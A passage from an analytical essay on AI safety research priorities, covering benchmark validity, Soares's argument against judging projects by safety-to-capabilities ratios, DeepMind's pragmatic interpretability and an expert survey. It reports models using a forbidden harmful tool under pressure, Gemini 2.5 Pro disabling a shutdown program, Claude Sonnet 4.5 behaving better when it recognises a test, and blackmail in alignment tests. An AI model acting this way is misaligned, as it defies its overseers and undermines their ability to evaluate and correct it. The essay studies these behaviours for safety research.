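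Each of their 979 scenarios gives a model a job and two tools that could each do it. The instructions forbid one of the tools and spell out the harm it would cause. The permitted tool always returns an error, and the model learns that the error is not its fault. The model can keep trying, give up or use the forbidden tool. If it does not use the forbidden tool, it gets up to 12 messages that increase the pressure, for instance by bringing a deadline closer or hinting that another system may replace it. The tools are simulated, so a model doesn't need to know how to carry out a cyberattack to choose one.

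The 12 models in the study used the forbidden tool in 18.6% of scenarios on average without pressure, and in 46.9% with it. The figures under pressure ranged from 10.5% for OpenAI's o3 to 79.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some of the increase may come from having more chances to fail, because a run with pressure can last 156 turns and a run without it only 12. However, several models' failures usually came immediately after a pressure message, which suggests that the pressure itself had an effect.

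When Sehwag and colleagues asked the models whether they were allowed to use the forbidden tool, the models correctly answered "no" over 99% of the time. Nearly all of them would have received full marks on a test of knowledge. Some models also seemed to rely on the tool's name. When the forbidden tool had a harmless name but the same warnings, OpenAI's o4-mini chose it in 59.3% of scenarios, up from 15.8%.

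Safety in these scenarios had a correlation of only about 0.10 with a model's rating on LMArena, a public ranking based on users' votes. Sehwag and colleagues conclude that capability and safe behaviour are largely separate. But with only 12 models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere between about −0.5 and 0.6. It is also unclear what the votes measure. Sehwag and colleagues treat them as a sign of capability, whereas Ren and colleagues had tested an earlier version of the ranking as a measure of alignment and found that it had a 62.1% correlation with capabilities.

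### How the choice of models changes the result

Small samples have already misled researchers in this area. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) tested up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025 on each of four safety benchmarks for agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks. One benchmark, R-Judge, has a model read records of what other agents did and decide whether each is safe. Another, AgentHarm, gives the model harmful tasks to carry out.

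Wang and colleagues found that the correlation between recognising harmless records on R-Judge and performance on AgentHarm depended heavily on which models they included. With seven models it was −0.64, which suggested a trade-off, but with 18 it was +0.02. When they drew random groups of seven from the 18, a quarter of the groups gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction. Leaving out a single company's models could move the result for all 18 to −0.22 or +0.39.

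Wang and colleagues also found a weaker correlation between capabilities and safety in a larger group of models. They measured capabilities with two exams, MMLU and GPQA, and safety by whether a model avoided blackmail and leaking secrets in fictional situations. The correlation was −0.44 among the original 21 models, meaning that more capable models tended to behave worse, but −0.16 among 40. The change could plausibly be zero, and the 40 models include the original 21, so the researchers do not claim that newer models depart from the pattern. They planned later stages after seeing earlier results and describe all their analyses as exploratory.

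Ren and colleagues used 26 chat models, which is enough to trust their highest figures. They report 78.7% for MT-Bench, and by a standard approximation the true value is probably between about 58% and 90%. The true value for Discrim-Eval, reported as 33.2%, could be anywhere from slightly below zero to about 64%, so it is much less certain that this benchmark is independent of capabilities. The real uncertainty is larger still, because models from the same company tend to resemble each other.

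The choice of companies in the sample also matters. *ELBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI in education, found a correlation of −0.35 between safety and general capability across nine models. But general-purpose Chinese models had the highest safety scores, and the three American models were all in the bottom four. Nine models are too few to tell whether greater capability or something else about how these companies train their models explains the result.

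Testing the same models many times does not solve the problem. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) tested ten models in ten languages, which gave 100 pairs of MMLU and attack success scores. Attacks succeeded less often where MMLU scores were higher (correlation −0.47), but the correlation fell to −0.03 when the researchers removed the average for each model and each language. It had come from overall differences between models and between languages, and a model that did unusually well on MMLU in a particular language was not unusually safe in that language.

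### Low correlations and benchmarks that measure something else

Ren and colleagues say that a low correlation with capabilities does not show that a benchmark is good. A benchmark that gave models random scores would have a correlation of about zero, and it would be useless.

R-Judge is a good example of what can go wrong. Its main score, F1, combines precision (how many of the records a model calls unsafe really are) with recall (how many of the unsafe records it finds). Of the 571 records, 52.7% are unsafe. A program that answers "unsafe" every time therefore has a precision of 0.527 and a recall of 1:

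F1 = 2 × 0.527 × 1 ÷ (0.527 + 1) = 0.690

Wang and colleagues found that five of 21 models scored lower than this, although all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent.

R-Judge's correlation with capabilities depends on how researchers score the answers. The correlation with MMLU was 0.76 for F1 and only 0.16 for specificity, the share of safe records that a model correctly labels safe. Specificity is less tied to capabilities, but a program that answers "safe" every time would get a perfect score on it. Balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on safe and unsafe records, avoids this problem because a program that always gives the same answer scores only 0.5. However, balanced accuracy has a correlation of 0.71 with MMLU. Wang and colleagues recommend reporting how many records of each kind a model gets right and wrong, and not relying on F1 alone when recognising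 safe records matters.

AgentHarm has a different weakness, which is that it counts an agent as safe even if the agent tries to carry out a harmful task and fails. Llama 3.1 8B, one of the least capable models in the group, had the best safety score, but it may have refused the tasks or been unable to do them. On R-Judge, the same model called 96% of harmless records unsafe. AgentHarm still seems to measure something real, because its scores had a correlation of 0.72 with scores on a separate test of resistance to jailbreaks after Wang and colleagues adjusted for knowledge.

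A safety score sometimes measures a company's filters rather than its model. In *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026), GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 got perfect safety scores because their companies' filters blocked every dangerous prompt before it reached the model. These filters protect the public, but researchers can't tell from the scores whether training has made the models themselves safer.

Comparing benchmarks with each other can reveal some of these problems. Two benchmarks that both measure bias should rank models in roughly the same order. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) checked this by running 53 models on 56 benchmarks and keeping 48 that ranked models reliably. Capabilities benchmarks with the same label agreed fairly well, but safety benchmarks often did not. Some pairs of safety benchmarks labeled as measuring the same thing, such as bias or refusal,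 had correlations near or below zero.

BBQ, a bias benchmark, is the clearest case of a misleading label. In a typical question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model must say who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model may answer "John", but so may an unbiased model that reasons badly. BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, by 0.15 on average. This matters because companies often report BBQ accuracy as their only measure of bias for a new model.

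Desai and colleagues also found that a benchmark's grading method predicted which other benchmarks it would agree with more accurately than its subject did. In particular, benchmarks judged by a language model tended to agree with one another. Two of them may therefore seem to confirm each other partly because they are graded the same way.

Benchmarks can disagree without any of them being bad. As Desai and colleagues point out, "bias" may cover several largely unrelated properties, and people expect different behaviour in different settings. Some benchmarks do measure something distinct. Models that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones. OR-Bench tests for this excessive caution, and it clearly belonged with other tests of the same problem rather than with tests of capability.

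Their results also support Ren and colleagues. Benchmarks for reasoning and knowledge rank models so similarly that combining them into one capabilities score seems reasonable. Several kinds of safety benchmark, including those for ethics and privacy, were also more strongly linked to capabilities than to other benchmarks of the same kind. The main patterns were the same for models released before and after October 2024, so they do not seem to be specific to one generation of models.

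### High correlations and properties that still matter

Truthfulness still matters even though more capable models are more truthful. A chatbot's wrong medical advice can harm a patient even if the next model will probably make fewer mistakes. Ren and colleagues argue only that companies will improve such properties anyway as they build better models, so safety researchers may do more good by working on problems that persist or get worse. A high correlation with capabilities is mainly evidence that a problem is not neglected, in the sense used in the earlier comparison between fields.

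A high correlation is only partial evidence of that, because Spearman's correlation uses ranks and ignores the size of the differences. If 26 models scored between 40% and 42% on a test of truthfulness, in exactly the order of their capabilities, the correlation would be 100%. But the best model would fail most of the test, and making models more capable would barely raise the scores. Ren and colleagues therefore also look at how steeply safety scores rise with capabilities, and they consider a benchmark most open to abuse when the rise is both steep and consistent.

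A high correlation could also arise because the companies that build the most capable models spend the most on making them safe. If so, some of the improvement comes from safety work rather than from greater capabilities. Ren and colleagues' results for base models, which have not yet been trained to act as chatbots, help to test this. For base models, the correlation was 69.7% for TruthfulQA and 64.2% for MT-Bench, compared with 81.2% and 78.7% for chat models. Most of the link was therefore present before chatbot training, though that training may account for some of it.

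A benchmark whose scores correlate strongly with capabilities can still provide good evidence about a particular method. Suppose a new training method raises one model's score on TruthfulQA by ten points without changing its scores on capabilities tests. That is a gain in safety by Hendrycks and Mazeika's standard, even though larger models also do better on TruthfulQA. Similarly, the Brier score can be a fair way to compare calibration methods on a single model.

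Ren and colleagues accept this but doubt that people will keep to it. Early research on whether image classifiers could cope with blurred or noisy pictures used measures that corrected for general accuracy, but later researchers switched to measures on which a more accurate model automatically does better. Ren and colleagues prefer benchmarks on which greater capability doesn't help, so that nobody has to remember to correct for it. Such a benchmark is the safer choice where one exists, but R-Judge's specificity score shows that a low correlation with capabilities is not enough reason to choose a measure.

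Strongly negative correlations also need careful interpretation. WMDP tests for dangerous knowledge, so a more capable model will almost certainly get a worse safety score. A company can't use this benchmark to present a more powerful model as safer, but it could improve its score just by releasing a weaker one. Researchers who remove dangerous knowledge from a model therefore still need to show that its other abilities are intact.

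For the researcher choosing between truthful answers and anomaly detection, the 81.2% for TruthfulQA is a reason to aim for honesty or calibration instead of accuracy. Anomaly detection has no comparable figure because Ren and colleagues left it out for lack of a well-established benchmark.

### Soares's objection to the ratio

Even perfect measurements would not settle whether a project that advances both safety and capabilities is worth doing. Nate Soares rejects the common defence that such a project is good on balance because it helps alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) more than it helps capabilities. He thinks most projects defended this way do more harm than good.

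Soares illustrates the objection with a simple model. Suppose that aligning AGI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 divide into five-year pieces that many people can work on at once. The other 100 consist of four problems that each take 25 years, no matter how many people work on them. If AGI is 26 years away, there is just enough time. Now suppose a project completes all 900 person-years of the divisible work immediately but brings AGI two years closer. Its ratio of safety to capabilities looks very good, but only 24 years are left, which is too little time to solve any of the four long problems.

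Soares thinks that the work of studying how current models behave can mostly be divided among many people, but that finding the right theoretical concepts may take a generation, as it often has in mathematics and physics. Soares is therefore more tolerant of theoretical research that might advance capabilities, as long as researchers are careful about what they publish.

The example depends heavily on its dates. If AGI is 40 years away, losing two years does no harm, because 38 is still enough. If it is ten years away, the long problems will not be solved in either case. The two years matter only if AGI would otherwise arrive between 25 and 27 years from now. With many problems of different lengths, any lost time might leave one of them unsolved, so the objection still holds, but a project only risks doing harm instead of being certain to. Most projects also lose far less than two years.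 Christiano and Habryka's estimates of the time lost to ChatGPT as a whole ranged from one to 16 weeks.

The premise that some research can't be hurried is plausible. Epoch AI's *parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* criticises forecasts that assume every doubling of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion. But the same limit applies to capabilities research, which would give safety researchers more time than those forecasts imply. The 25-year figure also assumes that people do the theoretical work. If AI systems can do it faster, the long problems will take less time, provided that someone can check the results.

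One reader of Soares's argument raised a further problem with the ratio. Other companies and governments may not use a new safety method even if it works, but they have an obvious commercial reason to use an advance in capabilities. A project can therefore look good when both effects are first measured and turn out worse once other developers adopt only the capabilities advance.

The usual reply to Soares is that researchers can study some safety problems only on capable models, so somebody has to build them. There is good evidence for the first claim. Sycophancy got worse as models became more capable, so anyone who tested only small models would have underestimated it. AgentHarm is no use for testing a model that cannot use tools. Debate between AI systems also needed much larger models than Christiano had expected.

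The second part does not follow. Ren, Sehwag, Wang, Desai and their colleagues all tested models built by others, as Hendrycks and Mazeika advise safety researchers to do. Some safety-minded teams answer that they must build powerful AI before their rivals do because their own motives are better. Hendrycks and Mazeika doubt that any team could count on keeping a large lead, and think the same money might reduce risk more if spent directly on safety research. If a problem appears only in a company's unreleased models, the company could often let outside researchers test them.

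## Google DeepMind's interpretability team: choosing projects by a theory of change

The tests that Ren and colleagues proposed can only assess benchmarks and methods that already exist, but a team choosing its next project has to judge work that hasn't produced anything yet. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Nanda and colleagues described how the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind now does this, and acknowledged that some of its earlier work had taught it little. They explained that the team had stopped trying to completely reverse-engineer neural networks and now starts from a theory of change for how a project could help AGI turn out well.

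### Why the team gave up full reverse-engineering

Researchers can see every number inside a neural network, but they don't know what most of the numbers mean. If they understood all of them, they might be able to confirm that a model never tries to deceive anyone. Wiblin, who interviewed the team's leader, Neel Nanda, in July 2025, reports that Nanda once hoped to achieve this but now thinks it probably won't happen. Nanda used to think interpretability had a small chance of making an enormous difference to safety, but now thinks it has a high chance of making a moderate difference, as one safeguard among several.

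The team had run into several obstacles. Its best tools for breaking activations down into concepts left a large, persistent error. When a researcher switches off one component of a network to find out what it does, other components may compensate and hide the effect. Recent models also do much of their interesting work through long written reasoning and repeated tool use, while most interpretability methods were designed to explain how a network produces a single word.

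Meanwhile, the models had become more interesting to study. Researchers had speculated for years that a model might recognise a safety test and behave better because of it, but they had seen only minor signs of this before 2025. The team also noticed that the field's useful results, such as explaining why a model had behaved strangely, had all come from a very incomplete understanding of the models.

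Nanda and colleagues call reverse-engineering one bet among several and do not ask everyone to stop, but they argue that the next researcher to join the field would probably do more good with practical work. They assume the reader wants AGI to go well and wants results within about ten years. They would still want frequent feedback if AGI were 20 years away, because they think long-term progress usually consists of shorter steps.

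### A year of work on sparse autoencoders

The team's change of mind owed a lot to its experience with sparse autoencoders, a tool for finding concepts in a network's activations. A network can represent more concepts than it has numbers, because each concept can be a pattern across many numbers. Suppose a tiny network uses two numbers for three concepts. "Dog" is the pattern (1, 0), "Paris" is (0, 1) and "anger" is (0.6, 0.8). A researcher who sees the activation (3, 4) can explain it in two ways:

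(3, 4) = 3 × dog + 4 × Paris

(3, 4) = 5 × anger

A sparse autoencoder is designed to favor the explanation that uses fewer concepts, in this case anger, on the assumption that only a few concepts matter at any moment. It is a separate network that rewrites each activation as a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, and then rebuilds the original from that list. It learns patterns that work across a huge number of activations, without being given a list of concepts. Researchers then look at the text that triggers each pattern, or "feature", to guess what it stands for.

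Researchers usually scored these tools on how accurately they rebuilt the activations for a given number of active features. The team spent much of 2024 on them and found designs with better scores, but nobody knew how useful a better score was. A perfect score would have been wonderful but was unrealistic, and the team could not tell what a researcher could do with an error of, say, 10% that was impossible with 20%. In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) said he did not think he had learned much in the first half of 2024.

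The team then asked what sparse autoencoders could do that simpler tools couldn't. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, who carried out the main test, wanted a task that other people cared about, that they could describe without mentioning interpretability, and that they expected to suit sparse autoencoders. They chose detecting harmful requests, including disguised ones. They trained detectors on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 from different sources, with different disguises. They thought a detector that relied on a few meaningful concepts would be less likely to learn accidental quirks of the training examples, and so would work better on new ones.

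The competing method was a linear probe, about the simplest detector there is. It multiplies each number in the activation by a weight learned from labelled examples, adds up the results and flags the input if the total is high enough. The probe was nearly perfect, even on the new examples. A detector that used a single feature from the sparse autoencoder could not fit even the training data. One that used about 20 features fitted the training data but did clearly worse than the probe on the new examples. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half of the gap with the probe.

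Smith and colleagues also trained a linear probe on the autoencoder's reconstructions of the activations. It did worse on the new examples than a probe trained on the original activations, which suggests that the autoencoder had discarded information about harmful intent. The researchers could not tell from a better reconstruction score whether the autoencoder had kept the information they needed.

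The sparse autoencoder did help in one way, by revealing that harmful and harmless examples in the training data differed in irrelevant formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets. The team corrected this. But Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found that simpler methods could detect such problems about as well. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post about the same research, warns that a better rebuilding score may be a poor guide to performance on practical tasks.

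Smith and colleagues acknowledge that one disappointing test would not have been enough to change the team's plans. But other groups had found similar weaknesses when they used sparse autoencoders to remove knowledge from models or to steer their behaviour, and the team reasoned that if the tool were a real breakthrough, convincing successes would not be so hard to find. There were exceptions, such as a study in which sparse autoencoders seemed better at detecting personal information, though not when all the data were in English. The team concluded that sparse autoencoders are good for discovering things nobody thought to look for, but that researchers who already know which concept they want should use something simpler. The team then moved most of its effort to other work.

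### From a theory of change to a task

The team's procedure is meant to reveal sooner when a project is going nowhere. Researchers first work out how their research could help AGI go well. They then choose a long-term goal that would be a real step in that direction, which the team calls a "North Star". Because the goal usually concerns future systems, they also need a proxy task, a measurable task on today's models that stands in for it. These are some of the team's examples:

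| Theory of change | Long-term goal | Proxy task |
|---|---|---|
| Developers need to know whether future models are safe | Stop models behaving differently in tests | Find behaviour in a current model that depends on recognising a test, and suppress the recognition |
| Developers need to catch an AI that secretly works against them | Identify hidden goals in powerful systems | Train a model to have a hidden goal, and see whether researchers who have not been told the goal can find it |
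| Developers need more control over what training teaches a model | Control training when the data contain a misleading clue | Stop a model learning a clue that appears in every training example, without changing the data |

Researchers should judge a proxy task by whether success on it would convince them that they were closer to the long-term goal. Sparse autoencoder scores failed this test because nobody could say what an improvement would show. Nanda also narrows the choice to problems that interpretability researchers are especially well placed to solve, whether or not the work counts as interpretability. The team favours problems that few others have studied.

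Once they have a task, researchers should first try the methods that take the least effort, such as changing the prompt or reading the model's written reasoning. The team did this when Gemini 2.5 Pro seemed to resist being shut down. The model was working through a list of maths problems when it learned that a shutdown would come before it finished. It sometimes disabled the shutdown program, even after being told to allow the shutdown.

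The model's reasoning suggested that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When the researchers added that the shutdown took priority over the maths, the model always complied. That result is ambiguous, because the added instruction made the order both clearer and stronger. But Nanda told Wiblin that the model also stopped resisting when it was told that another model would finish the problems. This is better evidence of confusion, because the message removed the model's reason to resist without ordering it to do anything. Confusion may not explain every model's resistance, since another research group found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted even with the clearer instruction.

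The team ended the project there, without using its specialised tools. Nanda thought the result was useful anyway. He wants policymakers to believe safety researchers who report something alarming, so researchers also have to say when an alarming demonstration has an innocent explanation.

Researchers can also start from curiosity, as long as they set a time limit. The team aims for two weeks. It recommends exploring freely, starting with something likely to be useful for several reasons, such as real examples of deception in current models. When the time is up, researchers look for a task that would show whether they have found something real. If they can't find one, the team recommends extending the project at most once, again with a time limit, or moving on.

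For example, two researchers supervised by the team were using sparse autoencoders to study why models make things up. They found features that seemed to track whether the model knew any facts about a person or thing. To test this, they changed the strength of these features while the model was answering. They could make it invent an answer where it would normally have said "I don't know", or say "I don't know" to an easy question. They had not planned this test when they began, which the team accepts as long as researchers test a prediction about behaviour that could turn out to be false.

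### The audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5

The team's main example is Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in 2025. In Anthropic's existing alignment tests before release, the model's rate of misbehaviour unexpectedly dropped to 0%, but the model had also become much better at recognising that it was being tested. Researchers led by Jack Lindsey found a pattern in its activations associated with being tested and subtracted it while the model was running, a technique called steering. This only partly suppressed the recognition, but the rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8%.

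The example fits the team's argument well. The long-term goal was to test future models that may recognise every test, and Sonnet 4.5 was one of the first models researchers could practise on. Lindsey's team found the pattern by comparing the model's activations on a single pair of prompts, without needing to understand in detail how the model recognised a test. Features from sparse autoencoders worked no better, although researchers had spent years trying to find cleaner concepts with them.

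Nanda and colleagues consider today's alignment tests highly contrived, so the 8% is not an estimate of how often Sonnet 4.5 misbehaves with real users. They also say that the pattern might include something related to misbehaviour itself, so subtracting it could have caused the additional bad behaviour instead of uncovering it. They doubt this happened, but say that researchers using the method need to check.

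Other accounts support a cautious reading. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that steering increased misbehaviour only "in some cases". Fortune (2025) reports that Apollo Research, which tested the model independently, could not rule out that the model's low rate of deception was partly due to its recognising tests. In *Claude Sonnet 4.5*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz thought this was not the main reason for the improvement, because the model also behaved better in situations it could not have distinguished from ordinary use.

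Nanda and colleagues write that Anthropic's ability to test the model had broken and that interpretability researchers fixed it. "Fixed" is too strong, because the method only partly suppressed the problem. But the researchers did establish that 0% was misleading, which is useful for a company deciding whether to release a model, even if nobody knows the true figure.

### When a proxy stops tracking the goal

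A team that judges itself by a proxy task can get better at the task without getting closer to its goal. Nanda and colleagues give the example of a lie detector that works only when a model writes something like "I should lie now". It could get a perfect score on a test made up of such cases and still miss every careful lie. They advise researchers to keep looking for ways their proxy could mislead them, and to replace it when it no longer tracks the long-term goal.

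One reader of their essay asked whether Anthropic could steer Sonnet 4.5 the other way for ordinary users, so that it always believed it was in a test. That might bring measured misbehaviour back to 0%. But the model would behave well only because it thought somebody was checking, and developers could no longer tell how it would act otherwise.

The audit carried a similar risk, because even careful researchers could end up favouring the steering pattern with the most dramatic result. Lindsey warned against choosing a pattern because it produced more misbehaviour, since the rate of misbehaviour would then no longer be evidence about the model. But several patterns stopped the model from mentioning tests without leading to any blackmail, one of the behaviours Anthropic was testing for. The researchers had to explore further to understand why.

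Another reader doubted that current models were good stand-ins for future ones, since some methods for getting a model to reveal a secret work only because today's models don't guard against them. This reader preferred to test the methods on a model that had been given the awareness future systems will probably have. One of the essay's authors agreed that this could answer a narrow question, but thought that researchers who explored such an artificial model freely would mostly discover its quirks.

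Yogesh's 2026 blog post *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* makes a broader criticism. Yogesh argues that researchers can judge interpretability by whether it improves understanding or by whether it improves a safety measure, and that the second standard tends to replace the first. Interpretability methods have to compete with simple methods that take less work. The projects that survive are those that improved the measure, even if the researchers learned nothing about how the model works. Yogesh thinks people should commit to either understanding or results, because those who attempt both may achieve neither.

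The post's main example is a tool from Anthropic that uses one language model to describe another's activations in words. Nobody can trace which part of an activation led to which part of the description, and the tool may describe thoughts the model never had. Anthropic gave the same warning, and it checked the tool's findings with other methods when auditing Claude Opus 4.6.

Nanda and colleagues had already answered part of this criticism. A proxy task can test understanding, such as discovering a hidden goal or predicting how a small change to a prompt will affect a model. They also don't mind if simple methods work best, because they care more about safety than about interpretability as a field. But Yogesh is right that a correct explanation with no use yet would have difficulty passing a two-week check, and that the team's procedure gives the researcher little reason to continue.

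### Whether breakthroughs can have a theory of change

Richard Ngo made a related objection in the comments on the essay. He thought that asking about impact, comparative advantage and results within ten years would steer people away from important science. Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially before they had come up with them. In Ngo's view, the greatest discoveries often come from open-ended curiosity.

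Nanda and colleagues expected this objection and admit it might be right. Team members disagree about how much curiosity-driven work to support, though all want some people in the field to do it. Their main reply is that researchers enjoy such work and so probably do too much of it already. They add that sticking with a great idea is easy compared with knowing which ideas are great, and that a researcher who sees signs of progress after two weeks can continue.

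Neither side has much evidence. Newton and Darwin are famous because they succeeded, and nobody has counted the curious people who spent as long on questions that led nowhere. The team says it finds it hard to tell how many researchers are really working on complete reverse-engineering.

*In Defense of Curiosity*, by the computer scientist David Bau (2025), uses a different example, comparing practical interpretability to the work of Venetian glassmakers, who by 1600 were grinding fine glass into spectacles. In 1609 Galileo used the same glass to build a telescope. He showed Venice's senators distant ships through it, which impressed them so much that they doubled his salary. He then pointed it at the sky, where it had no practical use, and discovered the moons of Jupiter. Bau wants interpretability researchers to be just as curious about what thinking is.

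A reader objected that Galileo was not idle, because he was already trying to work out whether the Earth goes round the Sun. Bau agreed and revised the text. In the revised version, Galileo looks more like the team's idea of a good explorer, with a new instrument, an unexplored place to point it and a question that observations could help to answer. But the team would also have asked him how the answer would benefit anyone, which he could not have explained.

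Another reader replied to Ngo that curiosity had driven much of the AI progress that safety researchers now worry about. Ngo answered that early AI researchers were trying to understand thought, and that deep learning took over when the field set that goal aside to pursue more measurable results. He admitted that such an explanation is easy to fit to events afterwards.

Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, objected to a different part of Ngo's comment. Ngo had complained that much of the field works on small improvements and no longer tries to solve alignment. Shah replied that nearly all progress comes from small improvements, and that work such as monitoring a model's reasoning could prevent a catastrophe even if nobody can be sure of that in advance.

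Ngo then clarified that he wanted more research that could reveal something fundamental about intelligence, and less that relies on engineering or mainly produces evidence to persuade politicians. He considered the team's new approach more principled than most of what he was criticising, but feared it would drift. For example, a project to stop models behaving differently in tests could turn into one that mostly supplies alarming demonstrations. He also said he could not tell whether most engineering work on safety does good or harm.

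Shah found this hard to reconcile with Ngo's belief that the chance of catastrophe is below 50%. Shah thinks of the chance of success as an S-shaped curve that is steepest in the middle. On a standard curve of this kind, an improvement that raises a 50% chance to 73% would raise a 1% chance to only about 2.7%. Ordinary improvements should therefore matter a great deal if the outcome is still open. Shah suggested three ways in which both of Ngo's beliefs could be true, but thought few people would really hold any of them. Success or catastrophe might already be almost certain, without anyone knowing which. Ordinary improvements might hardly matter today, but there might be time to do the necessary science. Or people might be almost unable to tell improvements from mistakes. That would be a strong claim about a whole field, although the long argument over RLHF shows that telling them apart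 is sometimes very hard.

Some researchers still want to understand networks completely, and they think they can measure their progress. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, by Leo Gao of OpenAI, compares full understanding to a proper debugging tool, which shows a programmer mistaken assumptions that trial and error might never reveal. Gao also expects that explanations of why a safety method works will remain useful when AI changes. One proposed measure is to replace parts of a network with what the researchers' explanation predicts and see whether the network still works. Every existing method scores zero on the strictest measures.

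Researchers have made progress on looser measures. In 2022 they needed more than two dozen large components to explain one simple behaviour. Gao and colleagues can now explain behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen much smaller components, although they had to train models designed to be easy to understand. These measures are better than the old sparse autoencoder scores because they test whether an explanation accounts for what the network does. It is still unclear how much of a large commercial model anyone could explain this way. One reader argued that no person could hold that much detail in mind. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* proposes instead training AI assistants to predict a model's behaviour from its activations and answer people's questions about it.

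### Lindsey's more exploratory practice

According to Nanda and colleagues, the Sonnet 4.5 work began when Lindsey's team wondered what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking it was in real use, and found that it blackmailed people more often. The team did not start from a theory of change, a long-term goal and a proxy task. Lindsey usually takes an interesting question and tries many methods until he understands what is going on. He finds objective tasks useful for checking a result at the end but not very helpful along the way, and he is wary of focusing on them too much.

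In another project that Lindsey supervised, researchers wanted to know what a chatbot's "assistant" character consists of. They spent a month or two trying things without a clear goal before they found a single pattern in the model's activations that seemed to represent the character. That gave them something to test, such as whether strengthening the pattern made the model harder to manipulate without making it less capable. Nanda and colleagues think the project might have made no progress if the researchers had started by looking for a proxy task.

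The DeepMind researchers give two reasons why Lindsey's team can work like this. It is often the first to look inside a new model, so almost anything it tries may turn up something interesting, and its members are unusually good at judging which leads to follow. The DeepMind researchers don't expect either to be true of most of their readers. Their caution is reasonable for a student who works on models that hundreds of others have already studied. But the best example of DeepMind's approach came from Lindsey's team, which followed only part of it, mainly the preference for simple methods and the final check against behaviour.

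### What interpretability added to audits in 2026

Anthropic has since made this kind of work a regular part of its audits. For a later system card, the report it publishes with a new model, Anthropic again suppressed a model's recognition that it was being tested, this time also in tests of deception, flattery and knowledge of biology. Anthropic has also used a model's internal features to investigate cases in which the model had left out worrying information.

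Researchers used sparse autoencoders to watch for problems during the training of Claude Mythos Preview, the subject of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). *Section 4b*, from a set of notes on the card, describes an automated system that regularly sampled transcripts and looked for features linked to deception, cheating on tasks or distress. *White-Box Interpretability*, from the same notes, lists other features the autoencoders found, including "security bypass" and "avoiding suspicion".

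The audit also suggested that a model can suspect it is being tested without saying so. *Evaluation Awareness*, also from these notes, reports that the model's activations indicated this suspicion in about 29% of transcripts from the main behavioural tests. Someone reading only the model's output would have missed many of these cases. The figure is uncertain because there is no independent record of what the model suspected. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that the model's activations largely distinguish tests from real use, but that this has so far had only modest effects on its behaviour.

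On this evidence, the team's bet on partial understanding looks better than it did in December 2025. The problem the team chose as its main example has persisted in newer models, and looking inside them gives auditors information they cannot get from the models' answers. The audits do not require a complete explanation of any network. The evidence counts only slightly against Gao, who is looking much further ahead than one year.

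The team's verdict on sparse autoencoders looks less certain. Anthropic used them to watch for deception and other concepts it had named in advance, although the team had found simpler probes more accurate for known concepts. Anthropic may have had good reasons, since one autoencoder covers many concepts while each probe needs its own labelled examples. Comparing the two methods on the same training transcripts would help settle the question.

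The team's use of two-week limits and proxy tasks also has less support than its choice of problems. Most of the evidence comes from Anthropic, which reports on its own audits and where Lindsey's team explores first and looks for a test later. Finding out whether the limits and proxy tasks lead to better research would require following the projects that Google DeepMind's team dropped as well as the ones it kept.

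## Expert rankings and the Singapore Consensus: setting priorities for a whole field

A team such as Google DeepMind's only has to choose between projects that its own members understand. A government or foundation deciding which safety research to fund has to compare subjects as different as data-centre security and the mathematics of decision-making, and nobody is an expert in all of them. Some organisations have therefore asked specialists to score research areas independently and ranked the areas by average score, while others have brought experts together to agree on a list.

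### How specialists scored 105 research areas

*Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025), from a think tank called the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), gives the most detailed ranking. It divides technical safety research into 105 areas. The team based its list on an existing review of open problems with language models, revised it after talking to about 15 experts, and left out policy and governance. Between December 2024 and March 2025 they invited 515 researchers, mainly people who had written well-known papers in each area, to rate the areas they knew. Only 53 responded, about one in ten. Of those who gave their background, roughly half worked in universities and most of the others in companies or non-profits.

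For each area, respondents said on a scale from 1 to 5 how far they agreed with two statements, which were in substance:

- Importance: solving the area's main problems and putting the solutions into practice would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, meaning more than 100 deaths or more than $10 billion in economic damage.
- Tractability: an extra $10 million over the next two years would bring significant, measurable progress.

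O'Brien and colleagues then multiplied the two averages:

promise = average importance × average tractability

The highest possible score is 25. Neglectedness, the third factor in the usual calculation, has no separate question. The tractability question partly covers it, because someone who thinks an area already has plenty of money should doubt that another $10 million would achieve much.

The scores rank research areas but don't reliably measure how far apart they are. A 5 for importance means that a respondent strongly agrees the research would significantly reduce risk, so research that would prevent a tenth of all severe harm could get the same score as research that would prevent half of it. For the same reason, an area with a promise score of 20 is not necessarily twice as promising as one with a score of 10.

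### What came top, what came bottom and where the experts disagreed

O'Brien and colleagues dropped 29 areas that had fewer than three ratings on either question, which left 76. These are some of the results:

| Rank | Research area | Importance | Tractability | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Forecasting new capabilities as models grow | 5.00 | 4.25 | 21.25 |
| 2 | Testing for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 4.67 | 4.33 | 20.22 |
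| 3 | Testing for deception, scheming and persuasion | 4.75 | 4.25 | 20.19 |
| 4 | Monitoring AI agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 19.70 |
| 13 | Validating and applying interpretability methods | 4.38 | 4.00 | 17.50 |
| 44 | Controlling access to models | 4.75 | 2.75 | 13.06 |
| 45 | Building AI systems that people can verify | 3.92 | 3.33 | 13.06 |
| 60 | Analysing features and circuits inside networks | 3.43 | 3.17 | 10.86 |
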